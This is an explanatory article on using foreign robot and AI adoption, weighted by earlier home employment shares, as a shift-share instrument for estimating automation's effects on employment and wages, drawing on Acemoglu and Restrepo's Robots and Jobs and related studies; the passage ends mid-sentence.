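# Foreign, lagged technology exposure as an instrument for measuring the effects of automation and AI on jobs

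## Why comparing adopters with non-adopters misleads, and what an instrument does

Economists who study automation want to know what happens to employment and wages when firms adopt a technology such as industrial robots or artificial intelligence (AI). They can rarely assign the technology to firms at random, so they use records of adoption, meaning actual use of the technology, and of what happened to jobs in the same firms, industries or regions. Foreign technology exposure is one method for estimating a causal effect from such records. It replaces a country's own adoption with adoption in other countries, weighted by how employment at home was spread across industries at an earlier date. Economists use it because directly comparing adopters with non-adopters can mislead.

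### What goes wrong with the plain comparison

Suppose car sales boom. Carmakers hire more people and also buy robots, because higher output makes the investment profitable. Anyone who then compares car plants with other plants will find that robots and jobs rose together, even though the sales boom caused both.

French data show this pattern. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023) follows 57,110 manufacturing firms between 1994 and 2013 and counts a firm as an adopter from the first year it imported an industrial robot. Only 859 firms did. After controls for permanent differences between firms and for yearly changes in each narrow industry, adoption was associated with about 11% higher employment. But adopters had already been growing faster than other firms for five years before they imported their first robot, and their employment advantage gradually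 faded afterwards.

The paper then replaced actual adoption with a measure fixed in advance: the share of each firm's 1994 workforce in jobs that robots can do, multiplied by the initial robot intensity of the other firms in the same industry. Firms that scored higher on this measure lost jobs relative to the rest, reversing the positive result found with actual adoption. By the paper's rough conversion, adoption that came from this source lowered employment in adopting firms by 2.81% a year relative to non-adopters.

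A booming market is an omitted cause, meaning a factor left out of the comparison that affects both adoption and jobs. A slump is another. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, give the example of a local recession in Detroit, which would hurt the car industry and affect local firms' decisions about robots. If the recession reduces both hiring and robot purchases, robots again look better for jobs than they are.

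Reverse causation, in which the state of the labour market drives adoption, often pushes the estimate the other way. A firm that cannot find workers has a reason to buy robots, and a plain comparison wrongly attributes its low employment to the robots rather than the shortage. Acemoglu and Restrepo trace much of the lead that fast-ageing countries such as Germany and Japan have in robotics to a relative shortage of middle-aged production workers. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's association, also expects labour shortages to raise demand for robots (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). The same shortage has the opposite effect on wage comparisons, because scarce workers earn more and robots therefore appear to raise pay. Unions that push up wages, another of Acemoglu and Restrepo's examples, could lead carmakers both to automate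 and to hire less. An industry in decline that automates to cut costs will also make robots look more harmful than they are.

Measurement error also matters a good deal with these data. Random mistakes in the adoption records shrink the estimated effect towards zero, whether the true effect is positive or negative. If half of the variation in recorded robot numbers is noise, the estimate is half the size of the true effect.

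Comparisons between firms can also mislead because adopting firms often grow at the expense of rivals that do not adopt, according to the literature summary in *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups*. The non-adopters are then a poor benchmark, because their competitors' automation has harmed them. This is one reason much of the research compares whole regions, where gains and losses at competing firms partly cancel out.

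### The instrumental-variable estimate

An instrument is a variable that shifts adoption but has no connection with the other causes of the outcome. Two equations show what it does. For each region, let Y be the change in the employment rate in percentage points, R the number of robots added per thousand workers, and Z the instrument:

Y = a + bR + e

R = c + dZ + u

The number of interest is b, the effect of one more robot per thousand workers. The term e stands for everything else that moves employment, such as booms, strikes and ageing, and u for everything else that moves adoption. A plain regression of Y on R does not give b. In a large sample it gives

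b + Cov(R, e) / Var(R),

where the second term is the bias. It is positive when regions buy robots in good times and negative when they buy them because workers are scarce. If the true effect is −0.5, and each extra robot tends to come with a boom worth 0.7 points of employment, the plain regression shows +0.2. More data will not help, because the bias does not shrink as the sample grows.

The instrument allows a different calculation. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that a one-unit rise in Z changes employment by b times d. The second equation on its own gives d, the change in adoption. Dividing one by the other leaves b:

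b = (effect of Z on Y) / (effect of Z on R) = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, R).

If a one-unit rise in the instrument raises adoption by 2 robots per thousand workers and lowers the employment rate by 1 percentage point, the implied effect is −1 divided by 2, or −0.5 percentage points per robot per thousand workers. The calculation does not use the robots that regions bought because of a boom or a shortage at home. It also removes the bias from random errors in the adoption records, as long as the instrument does not contain the same errors.

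Two conditions have to hold. The first, which economists call relevance, is that the instrument predicts adoption at home. The regression that measures how strongly it does so is called the first stage. Relevance matters because the estimate is a fraction with the first-stage effect as its denominator. Suppose the instrument also has a small connection with employment, of 0.1 points, that is unrelated to robots. This shifts the estimate by 0.05 points per robot if the first-stage effect is 2 robots, but by 1 point per robot, twice the effect in the example, if it is 0.1 robots.

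The other condition, the exclusion restriction, is that the instrument must be related to home employment only through adoption at home. It must not share causes with home employment or affect it by another route. Researchers can check relevance in the data, but they can't observe the error term e, so they have to defend the exclusion restriction largely with argument and indirect checks.

The French study shows how hard such a check can be to interpret. Its main employment regression covers 36,584 firms, of which only 576 ever imported a robot. Dropping those 576 leaves the estimate unchanged to three decimals. If exposure reduces employment only through robots, it should have no effect in firms without them. But customs records miss robots bought from domestic suppliers, so many of the firms that never imported a robot may still have had some. Firms with many welders and assemblers in robot-heavy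 industries may also have been losing jobs for other reasons. The study added a long list of controls and the result held, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Shares and shifts

Technology data usually come by industry, while questions about jobs are often about regions. A shift-share instrument connects the two. Its value for a region is the sum, over all industries, of the industry's share of the region's employment times the change in adoption in that industry (the shift).

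Suppose carmaking gained 40 robots per thousand workers, food processing gained 5 and every other industry gained none. A region with 10% of its workers in carmaking and 10% in food processing scores 0.10 × 40 + 0.10 × 5 = 4.5. A region with 1% in carmaking and 10% in food processing scores 0.9. Every region faces the same shifts, so the scores differ only because the regions have different shares of their workers in each industry.

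Economists call such a score exposure. It measures how strongly a technology stands to affect a region, industry or occupation, given its make-up. The construction is also common outside research on robots. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) reports that about one in eight instruments in the working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a large American research network, is explicitly labelled "shift-share". Its leading example is a study of the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports into the United States in the 1990s and 2000s. Because these imports may partly reflect American demand and productivity, the study used the growth of Chinese imports in other countries. It weighted each industry's growth by that industry's share of employment in each American commuting zone, a group of counties that forms one local labour market.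 Foreign technology exposure applies the same method to robots or AI instead of Chinese goods.

### What economists can measure

Nearly all studies of robots use data from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which collects yearly installations by country, customer industry and application from robot suppliers and fills gaps with figures from national associations. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three axes, which includes welding arms but not conveyor belts or looms. By the IFR's latest count, factories worldwide had 5 million robots in use in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, including 354,000 in China and almost 38,500 in the United States.

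The robot counts are better than anything available for most technologies, but they are less precise than they look. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022) point out in *Tracking the Rise of Robots* that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) gathers them mainly to inform its own members, and that each robot counts as one unit whatever its size or quality. About 30% of the robots in the data Acemoglu and Restrepo used had no recorded industry, so they allocated these across industries in proportion to the rest. Until 2010, the IFR did not separate its North American figures by country.

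The stock of robots in use is also an estimate. For every country except Japan, the IFR assumes that each robot leaves service after exactly twelve years, so it adds up the last twelve years of installations. Müller cites a pilot study from 2000 that suggested a life closer to 15 years, while some of the newer low-cost robots may last less than five. An instrument built from European counts can remove errors peculiar to the American ones, such as the pooling of North America. It may not remove errors caused by the twelve-year rule, because the IFR applies that rule to both the European and American counts.

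AI has no equivalent of the robot count, and the available measures give different results. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which draws on a survey of firms, reports that 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The Bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the share at a similar 18%, but at 32% when larger employers are given more weight. The share is higher still when workers are surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of them used generative AI for work in November 2025.

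Survey wording also affects measured adoption. The Census Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", but in November 2025 it switched to "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A rise in measured adoption across that date mixes real growth with the effect of a broader question, so a study that relies on changes over time has to account for the change in wording.

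AI adoption differs widely between countries, which is useful for anyone building an instrument from foreign adoption. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

Another measure comes from usage logs, in which AI companies sort conversations with their assistants by the work task each seems to serve. Researchers also score occupations by how far AI could, in principle, do or assist the tasks in each job. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares both measures with a national survey in which American workers reported which of their own tasks they used generative AI for. Across tasks, the survey and the logs of Claude, ChatGPT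 and Copilot correlated at less than 0.4 in every pairing. Much of the mismatch seems to come from classification. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing documents, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper are both counted there, because the classifier typically has no information about the user's occupation.

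The occupation scores did not match actual use closely either. Depending on the score, they accounted for 5% to 53% of the differences in adoption across occupations. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their scores suggested, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. Workers with a lot of autonomy often used it more. In most occupations, fewer than half the workers used AI, so even a perfect occupation score would miss much of the variation among workers.

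This is why exposure and adoption need separate names. A study that finds falling employment in highly exposed occupations has estimated only the numerator of the fraction above, the effect of exposure (Z) on employment (Y). Without the denominator, the effect of exposure on adoption, we can't calculate how much employment changes for a given increase in AI use. Exposure can still be a good instrument for adoption, but only if it predicts adoption and meets the exclusion restriction.

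### Adoption abroad as the instrument

The car industry shows why foreign data are useful. A wage dispute in Detroit may lead American carmakers to buy robots, but it gives Danish or Italian factories little reason to do so, while a better welding robot gives all of them a reason. If the same industries adopt quickly in many countries, the shared part of that adoption plausibly reflects what the technology can do, which is the part economists want to keep. Acemoglu and Restrepo, for instance, predict American adoption from adoption in five European countries.

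Using foreign data does not guarantee a reliable estimate, however. In one check, Bonfiglioli and colleagues replaced the robot intensity of each firm's French industry with the stock of robots in the same sector in the United States. The estimated job losses disappeared, and more exposed firms now had clearly faster sales growth. They suspect that the 13 broad sectors in the American data were too coarse to separate the effects of robots from those of rising demand.

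The proposed instrument is the technology's spread in other countries, weighted by home employment from before the technology arrived. These countries should preferably have few ties to home through trade, ownership, supply chains, finance or policy, because demand can rise in the same sector in different countries, and closely linked economies are especially likely to share such events. They should preferably also have adopted the technology earlier, because earlier adoption abroad cannot be a response to later, unforeseen events at home.

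## European robot adoption as an instrument for American adoption

Economists used variation from other places as an instrument well before they had data on robots. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, wanted to measure how much American shoppers gained from a new cereal, Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. He needed demand curves for cereal brands, which show how much people would buy at each price. He could not estimate these curves just by comparing sales with prices, because prices may also respond to demand.

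Hausman had weekly supermarket data from seven American metropolitan areas, and he used a cereal brand's prices in the other cities as instruments for its price in each city. He split each price into three parts. The first is the cost of making the cereal, which is the same everywhere because manufacturers ship it nationally. The second is a fixed gap between cities, caused by transport costs or local wages, which he removed. The third is temporary and local, such as the effect of a promotion in Chicago supermarkets. If these temporary movements are independent across cities, prices in Boston and Chicago move together only when costs change. A researcher needs such cost changes to trace out demand.

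Timothy Bresnahan, in a comment printed with Hausman's chapter, doubted that temporary movements in demand were independent across cities. A national advertising campaign or a fad raises demand for a brand in every city. If manufacturers respond by raising prices, the Chicago price reflects demand in Boston as well as costs, and the instrument fails. Both the method and the objection apply to foreign technology exposure, with countries in place of cities and the state of robot technology in place of the cost of cereal.

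Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, the study of the China shock described earlier, used the same reasoning across countries. For each of 722 commuting zones, they calculated an exposure to Chinese imports that amounts to

sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's employment) × (growth in US imports from China per American worker in that industry).

The instrument has the same form, but it replaces American imports from China with those of eight other high-income countries, and current employment with employment from ten years earlier. The countries are Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland, chosen because they had comparable trade data for the whole period. If Chinese factories became better at making furniture, imports of Chinese furniture should have risen in Switzerland and Australia as well as in the United States.

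In a plain regression, an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade was associated with a fall of 0.17 percentage points in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing. With the instrument, the fall was 0.60 points. Autor and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the gap between the estimates to errors in measuring local employment and the rest to the influence of American demand on imports. They also acknowledge a problem like Bresnahan's. If demand for the same goods rises in all rich countries together, the instrument does not remove its influence, and imports look less harmful than they are.

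### From robot counts to exposure

Acemoglu and Restrepo describe their strategy for robots as similar, with progress in robotics taking the place of rising Chinese productivity. They derive their formulas from a model in which making any product requires many tasks. Robots can perform some of the tasks, and workers have to do the rest. As robotics progresses, robots can perform more of the tasks, which displaces workers but also cuts costs. Lower costs raise the demand for labour in the remaining tasks and in other industries. In the model, the net effect on a region's employment is proportional to the sum of robotics progress across industries, with each industry weighted by its share of local employment.

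Progress of this kind is not directly observable, so the authors infer it from the number of robots. For each industry in each country they calculate what they call the adjusted penetration of robots:

penetration = (M₁ − M₀) / L − g × (M₀ / L)

Here M₀ and M₁ are the numbers of robots in the industry in 1993 and 2007, L is its employment in 1990 in thousands of workers, and g is the growth of its output between 1993 and 2007. The employment and output data come from EU KLEMS, a database of European industry accounts.

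The first term is the number of robots added per thousand workers. The second term subtracts the robots that the industry would have added just by growing. Suppose an industry had 100,000 workers in 1990, 200 robots in 1993 and 700 robots in 2007, and its output grew by 50%. It added 5 robots per thousand workers. But it started with 2 per thousand, so with unchanged technology it would have added 1 per thousand to produce 50% more. The adjusted penetration is 4. In practice the adjustment matters little, because most industries had few robots in 1993. The plain increase in robots per worker accounts for 96% of the variation in adjusted penetration across industries. Electronics is the exception, because it already had many robots and then grew fast.

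The next step is to average each industry's penetration over five countries:

European penetration = (Denmark + Finland + France + Italy + Sweden) / 5

The analysis covers 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing. The other six are broad groups such as construction, mining and services. Carmaking, plastics and chemicals, and metal products each gained more than 7.5 robots per thousand workers, while textiles, paper and printing gained few.

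A commuting zone's exposure to robots, which serves as the instrument, is then

exposure = sum over 19 industries of (industry's share of the zone's employment in 1970) × (European penetration).

The shares are from 1970 so that they predate the spread of robots. The adoption figures are not lagged. European robot installations between 1993 and 2007 predict American installations over the same years.

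Suppose that European penetration is 10 in cars, 1 in textiles and zero everywhere else. The formula, which uses no data on American robots, gives a region with 20% of its workers in cars and 5% in textiles an exposure of 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.05. A region with 2% in cars and 10% in textiles has an exposure of 0.02 × 10 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.30.

Among commuting zones, exposure was about one robot per thousand workers higher in Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile, than in Omaha, at the 25th. It was about nine robots per thousand workers higher in Detroit, near the top, than in West Palm Beach, near the bottom.

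The instrument also needs something to predict, so Acemoglu and Restrepo build an American counterpart:

US exposure = sum over 19 industries of (industry's share of the zone's employment in 1990) × (US penetration).

American adoption is harder to measure than European adoption because the IFR did not break American robots down by industry until 2004. For the main period, "Robots and Jobs" takes the change between 2004 and 2007 and scales it up to 14 years, which multiplies it by almost five. If American firms bought robots unusually fast in those three years, this method overstates the number added since 1993 and understates the effect of each one. As a check, the paper fills in the missing years using the total number of American robots, which the IFR has recorded since 1993. The estimated effect on employment barely changes, from −0.39 to −0.40. The European industry figures go back to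 1993, so the instrument also covers the years with no American breakdown.

The measure of US exposure spreads each industry's national robot adoption across commuting zones according to their employment in that industry, because no count of the robots in each zone exists. A zone with many car workers therefore receives a high score whether or not its own plants bought robots. For separate evidence of local adoption, "Robots and Jobs" uses the location of robot integrators, the companies that install, program and maintain robots. Zones with higher exposure had more integrators.

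### Why these five countries

The choice of countries was limited because only nine European countries have robot counts by industry going back to the 1990s. Japan also has long records, but it was left out on the IFR's advice because its data had undergone a major reclassification.

Acemoglu and Restrepo wanted those of the nine countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics. They reason that adoption in a leading country shows what the technology can do, and that American firms in the same industry will find the same robots useful. Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden all had more robots per worker than the United States in 1993 and invested more in them afterwards. Italy, France and Denmark also exported three to four times as much robot-related equipment per worker as the United States, and Germany, Finland and Sweden exported more than six times as much. Norway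 and the United Kingdom were behind on all these measures. Spain had automated its car plants quickly but did not lead in other industries.

Germany was also ahead of the United States in robot adoption, but "Robots and Jobs" excludes it from the main measure because it was too far ahead. The paper argues that German adoption may predict American adoption less well than adoption in countries closer to the American level. In the other five countries, robots per worker rose along nearly the same path as in the United States, though the American level was about 20% lower.

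The size of Europe's lead is not in itself a problem. If European penetration were twice as high in every industry, every zone's exposure would double and the estimated effect per American robot would stay the same. The instrument does require that the industries that automated fastest in Europe also automated fastest in the United States. Germany would be a poor guide only if its lead came with a different pattern across industries. "Robots and Jobs" reports alternative estimates that add Germany to the five countries, use all nine countries, use 1990 employment shares, or leave out the output adjustment to robot counts. The effect of exposure on employment and wages remained negative and statistically significant each time.

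Being technically ahead does not make these five countries economically distant from the United States. They are rich industrial economies that sell to many of the same markets, and according to Acemoglu and Restrepo, the leading countries export robotics technology to the United States. In the 2017 working-paper version of the study, they describe how such ties could undermine the instrument. If an American industry declines, both its American producers and their foreign competitors might respond by buying robots. European adoption would then partly reflect conditions in American industry, which the instrument is meant to exclude.

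### The estimates for employment and wages

The study covers the 722 commuting zones of the continental United States from 1990 to 2007, stopping before the Great Recession. The main outcomes are changes in the employment rate (private-sector employees as a share of the population) and in hourly wages. If robots eliminate mostly low-paid jobs, the average wage of those still employed rises even if nobody gets a raise. The study therefore tracks wages within 250 groups of workers defined by age, gender, education and race.

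They first estimate the reduced form, which is the direct relationship between the instrument and the outcomes. An increase in exposure of one robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of 0.45 percentage points in the employment rate and 0.88% in wages, relative to other zones. The regressions control for region, population characteristics, the size and type of local manufacturing, Chinese imports and the share of routine jobs. With region as the only control, the estimated fall in the employment rate is almost the same, at 0.44 points.

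A few zones in and around Michigan have very high exposure and could have driven the result. Without the most exposed 1% of zones, the effect on employment is larger, at 0.57 points, but less precisely estimated. A second test splits the period in 2000 and compares how each zone did when its own exposure rose faster with how it did when exposure rose more slowly. The estimated falls are 0.51 points for employment and 1.6% for wages.

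In the first stage, one more robot per thousand workers in the instrument predicts 1.15 more in US exposure. Dividing the reduced form by this figure gives the effect of American adoption:

employment: −0.45 / 1.15 = −0.39 percentage points

wages: −0.88 / 1.15 = −0.77%

These are the main estimates of the local effects of one more American robot per thousand workers, with standard errors of 0.09 and 0.15. The two regions in the example above differ in exposure by 1.75, so the first stage predicts a difference of about 2.0 American robots per thousand workers. The employment rate should then fall by about 0.8 percentage points more in the region with the car plants.

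The paper repeats the exercise for other periods. The F-statistic in the table measures the strength of the first stage, and economists have traditionally wanted it to be at least 10.

| Period | First stage | F-statistic | Employment rate (points) | Hourly wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | 1.15 | 34 | −0.39 | −0.77% |
| 1990–2014 | 1.15 | 73 | −0.25 | −1.13% |
| 2000–2007 | 0.75 | 124 | −0.59 | −1.19% |
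| 2000–2014 | 0.93 | 299 | −0.34 | −1.60% |

Every estimate is negative, but the size varies considerably with the period. Extending the data to 2014 reduces the effect on employment and increases the effect on wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages in the affected zones kept falling, which brought back some of the lost employment. The first stage is strongest for the periods that start in 2000, which overlap most closely with the years of American industry data.

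The United States added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, or roughly one per thousand workers. A local effect of 0.39 points means that each robot in a zone reduced employment there by about six people, compared with other zones. "Robots and Jobs" assumes, from engineering studies, that one robot does the work of only about three people. Much of the estimated loss occurred outside factories, as laid-off workers spent less at local businesses. Manufacturing accounts for only 0.16 of the 0.45-point fall in the reduced form, and construction, shops and personal services also lost jobs.

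Within manufacturing, the losses were concentrated in the industries that use many robots, and among occupations they fell mainly on machinists, assemblers, welders and other blue-collar workers. One would expect this pattern if robots caused the losses. The authors expected to find gains for the most educated workers but did not. About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs stopped looking for work, and the rest were still looking. Some people may have moved away, but the estimates for migration are imprecise.

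Acemoglu and Restrepo also compared the 19 industries directly. An increase of one robot per thousand workers in an industry's European robot penetration was associated with a 0.9% fall in that industry's total wage bill in the United States, after controls for Chinese imports and broad industry type. Output, measured as value added, grew faster in the industries that adopted more robots. Shrinking demand is therefore an unlikely explanation for the losses, because it would normally reduce output as well as jobs.

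### From relative to aggregate effects

The local estimates come from comparing commuting zones, so they measure the relative effect of robots, which is how much worse a zone with more robots did than a zone with fewer. They do not measure the aggregate effect on national employment, because the comparison removes any effect that robots had on all zones equally.

Suppose one zone adds a robot per thousand workers, a second adds none, and the employment rate in the first falls by 0.39 points relative to the second. The rate may have fallen by 0.39 points in the first zone and stayed the same in the second. Or it may have fallen by 0.19 points in the first and risen by 0.20 in the second, because robots made goods cheaper and people everywhere had more to spend. The regression gives −0.39 in both cases, but if the zones are the same size, total employment falls in one case and hardly changes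 in the other. Robots could also reduce employment in zones that do not have them, for instance if automated factories take customers from factories elsewhere. The relative effect would then understate the total loss.

Autor and colleagues faced the same problem with Chinese imports. To estimate the national loss of manufacturing jobs, they multiplied their local effect by the national rise in imports. They acknowledged that this assumes an absolute effect, not just a relative one, and cited the large American trade deficit in support. They also made a correction that is relevant to robots. An instrument of this kind estimates the effect of imports that rose because China became more productive, and imports that rose because Americans wanted more goods may do less damage. They estimated that China's productivity growth accounted for 48% of the variation in import exposure and applied their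 estimate only to that part. This cut the share of the 1990–2007 decline in manufacturing employment that they attribute to China from 44% to 21%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo use their model to derive national effects from local ones, instead of assuming that the two are equal. In the version with trade, automation in one zone lowers the price of goods sold throughout the country and generates profits for owners throughout the country. Both effects raise demand for labour in places that have no robots.

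"Robots and Jobs" first sets eight of the model's parameters using outside evidence. It assumes, for example, that robots cut the cost of the tasks they take over by 30% and that consumers switch fairly readily between similar goods from different zones. The two remaining parameters are how easily the local supply of robots expands and how strongly people's willingness to work responds to wages. The model has one equation for the local effect on employment and another for the local effect on wages, so the estimates of −0.39 and −0.77 determine both parameters. Their values imply that labour supply responds strongly to wages and that robot supply is fairly inflexible, which the paper attributes to the limited capacity of local integrators. The paper then uses the completed model to calculate the effect of adding one robot per thousand workers across the whole country.

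The estimated national effect is a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the employment rate and 0.42% in wages. The fall in employment amounts to about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot, which is roughly half the local effect. The model also implies that robot use should have risen by 136% over the period. The actual stock rose by 139%, which is a partial check on the model.

Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about these aggregate figures than about the local ones. They report that reasonable changes to the main parameters make little difference, but changing the model can matter much more. In the 2017 working paper, they estimated local effects of −0.37 points for employment and −0.73% for wages, almost the same as in the published article. Their preferred aggregate effect on employment was −0.34 points, or 5.6 jobs per robot, and −0.18 points when they counted only the losses in the industries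 most exposed to robots. The published model differs in several ways, including the addition of ordinary capital alongside robots and workers. Between the two versions, the estimated national job loss per robot fell by about two-fifths while the local estimate rose slightly, so the change came from the model, not the regional data.

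## What the exclusion restriction requires

The exclusion restriction combines two conditions, and a study can meet one but not the other. Applied papers often defend them as a single claim.

Independence requires that foreign adoption and home outcomes have no common cause, except causes that affect home outcomes only by changing home adoption. Exclusion in the narrow sense requires that foreign adoption affect home outcomes only by changing home adoption.

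### Independence and narrow exclusion

Suppose a job centre sends some unemployed people a letter inviting them to a training course, and a researcher uses the letter as an instrument for attending. If the letter does nothing except bring people to the course, narrow exclusion holds. But if the centre writes mainly to people who seem motivated, independence fails, because they would have found work sooner even without the course. *Unconfoundedness as an Information Constraint* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which an encouragement has no direct effect but depends on people's motivation or productivity.

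Now suppose the centre draws the names by lottery but puts a rail pass in each envelope. Independence holds because the winners are no more motivated than the losers, but narrow exclusion fails because the pass also helps people get to job interviews.

*Evaluating A Key Instrumental Variable Assumption Using Randomization Tests* (2019) defines both conditions using potential outcomes, meaning what would happen under each possible setting of the instrument and the treatment. Let D(z) be the treatment a person would take if the instrument had the value z. Let Y(z, d) be the outcome if the instrument had the value z and the treatment had the value d. Then the conditions are:

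- Independence: Z is independent of D(z) and Y(z, d), for every z and d, given the control variables.
- Narrow exclusion: Y(z, d) = Y(z′, d), for every z, z′ and d. Changing the instrument while holding the treatment fixed leaves the outcome the same.

In studies of robots, the treatment is home adoption and the instrument is built from foreign adoption. Four sets of causal paths matter:

- The effect to measure: home adoption → home jobs.
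- The source of relevance: technical progress → foreign adoption, and technical progress → home adoption.
- A failure of independence: common shock → foreign adoption, and common shock → home jobs.
- A failure of narrow exclusion: foreign adoption → home jobs.

If car sales fall across the rich world, plants in Italy may stop buying robots while plants in Michigan lay off workers. This common shock violates independence even if events in Italy have no effect on Michigan. If robots make Italian cars cheaper and Michigan plants lose customers as a result, this cross-border spillover violates narrow exclusion, even if Italian firms received their robots by lottery.

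In none of these paths does foreign adoption cause home adoption, since both respond to the same technology. Technical progress is therefore a common cause, and independence allows it only if it affects home jobs entirely through the adoption that the study counts. Suppose cheaper electronics improved both robots and computer-controlled machine tools. Industries that gained robots abroad would also have gained machine tools at home, and the estimated effect of robots would include the effect of the machine tools. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the impact of robots is distinct from that of other capital and technologies, so this is less of a worry for their result.

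Economists usually also assume no interference, meaning that one region's robots do not affect another region's jobs. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, notes that this assumption is often unreasonable in economics. He cites an experiment in which the average effect of job-training programmes changed substantially with their scale in a labour market. Interference between home regions makes it harder to infer national effects from local ones, and spillovers from abroad can also bias the local estimates.

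### Three parts of foreign adoption

The causes of adoption in a foreign industry fall into three groups, which have different consequences for the instrument.

| Part of foreign adoption | Example | Does it change home adoption? | Does it affect home jobs by another path? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide technical progress | A better welding robot | Yes | No, by assumption | Relevance |
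| Source-country causes | A Danish wage agreement | No | No, unless there are spillovers | Noise |
| Common shocks | A worldwide fall in car sales | Yes | Yes | Bias |

Causes specific to the home country are missing from the table because they should not appear in foreign adoption at all.

A Danish wage agreement may lead Danish firms to automate, but it does not affect robots or jobs in Ohio. Local events like this make foreign adoption a noisier measure of technical progress, which weakens the first stage and widens the margin of error but does not bias the estimate. Averaging over several countries, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do with five, cancels much of this noise but not the shocks that the countries share.

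Whether a shock biases an estimate depends on which effect the study measures. In *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018) identify one threat to the study of Chinese imports by Autor and colleagues. Technological change shared by the United States and other rich countries could have affected both imports and American jobs. In a study of robots, the instrument is meant to capture that shared change, and competition from China becomes a possible source of bias.

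Common shocks also make home and foreign adoption move together, so they can strengthen the first stage. The high F-statistics in "Robots and Jobs" therefore do not show whether European adoption predicts American adoption because of technology or because of shared demand.

### The size of the bias

The size of the bias follows from the equation for the outcome introduced earlier, Y = a + bR + e, where R is home adoption and e contains the outcome's other causes. Taking the covariance of each side with the instrument Z gives

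Cov(Z, Y) = b × Cov(Z, R) + Cov(Z, e).

Dividing by Cov(Z, R) shows that, in a large sample, the instrumental-variable estimate equals

b + Cov(Z, e) / Cov(Z, R).

The second term is the bias, which is the instrument's covariance with the outcome's other causes divided by its covariance with home adoption. Without spillovers, only common shocks contribute to the numerator, while both technical progress and common shocks contribute to the denominator.

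A numerical example shows how much of the bias foreign data can remove. Let t be technology, d common demand, h a shock in the home country and f a shock in the foreign country. The four are independent of each other and each has a variance of 1. Suppose that

home adoption = t + 0.5d + h

foreign adoption = t + 0.5d + f

outcome = −0.5 × home adoption + 0.4d + 0.4h.

The true effect of adoption on employment is −0.5, and other causes contribute 0.4d + 0.4h. Good economic conditions, whether worldwide or only at home, raise both adoption and employment.

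In the ordinary regression, the covariance of home adoption with the other causes is 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.6. The variance of home adoption is 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25. The bias is 0.6 / 2.25, or about 0.27, and the estimate is about −0.23.

With foreign adoption as the instrument, the home shock drops out of the numerator, which falls to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The denominator is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the bias is 0.2 / 1.25 = 0.16 and the estimate is −0.34. The instrument removes only 40% of the bias, because common demand still affects both foreign adoption and home jobs.

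Changing one assumption at a time shows what the result depends on. The true effect is −0.5 in every row.

| Change to the example | Ordinary estimate | Instrumented estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Foreign adoption does not respond to common demand | −0.23 | −0.50 |
| Foreign adoption responds twice as strongly to common demand | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Technology has a variance of 4 | −0.39 | −0.45 |
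| Technology does not vary | −0.02 | +0.30 |
| The foreign shock has a variance of 4 | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Each unit of foreign adoption also lowers the home outcome directly by 0.2 | −0.34 | −0.70 |

The instrument works best when technology advances at very different rates across industries, because common demand then accounts for less of the variation in adoption. If technology advances at the same rate in every industry, foreign adoption still predicts home adoption because both respond to demand, so the instrument would pass any test of relevance in a large enough sample. But the resulting estimate has the wrong sign and is further from the truth than the ordinary least squares estimate.

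More noise from the foreign country makes the estimate less precise but leaves it at −0.34. Averaging five source countries with independent national shocks would raise the correlation between the instrument and home adoption from 0.56 to 0.69, but the estimate would still be −0.34.

The last row adds a spillover in which foreign robots destroy some home jobs directly. The instrumented estimate wrongly counts these losses as effects of home robots. Source-country causes now bias the estimate too, because they reach home jobs through foreign adoption. Without the foreign shock f, the estimate would be −0.54 instead of −0.70.

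Failures of the two conditions can also offset each other. If the direct effect were −0.1 per unit instead of −0.2, the estimate would be −0.52, which is close to the truth only because the common shock and the spillover bias it in opposite directions. Common shocks don't always make robots look better for jobs, since a rise in labour costs across the rich world could make them look more harmful than they are.

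### Exogenous shares or as-good-as-random shifts

There are two main ways to justify the claim that a shift-share instrument is unrelated to e. One relies on the shares and the other on the shifts.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020), in *Bartik Instruments*, develop the argument from shares. (The title refers to the economist Timothy Bartik, whose name many economists use for shift-share instruments.) The argument treats the shifts as fixed numbers. With two industries, where s₁ and s₂ are a region's employment shares and g₁ and g₂ are the shifts,

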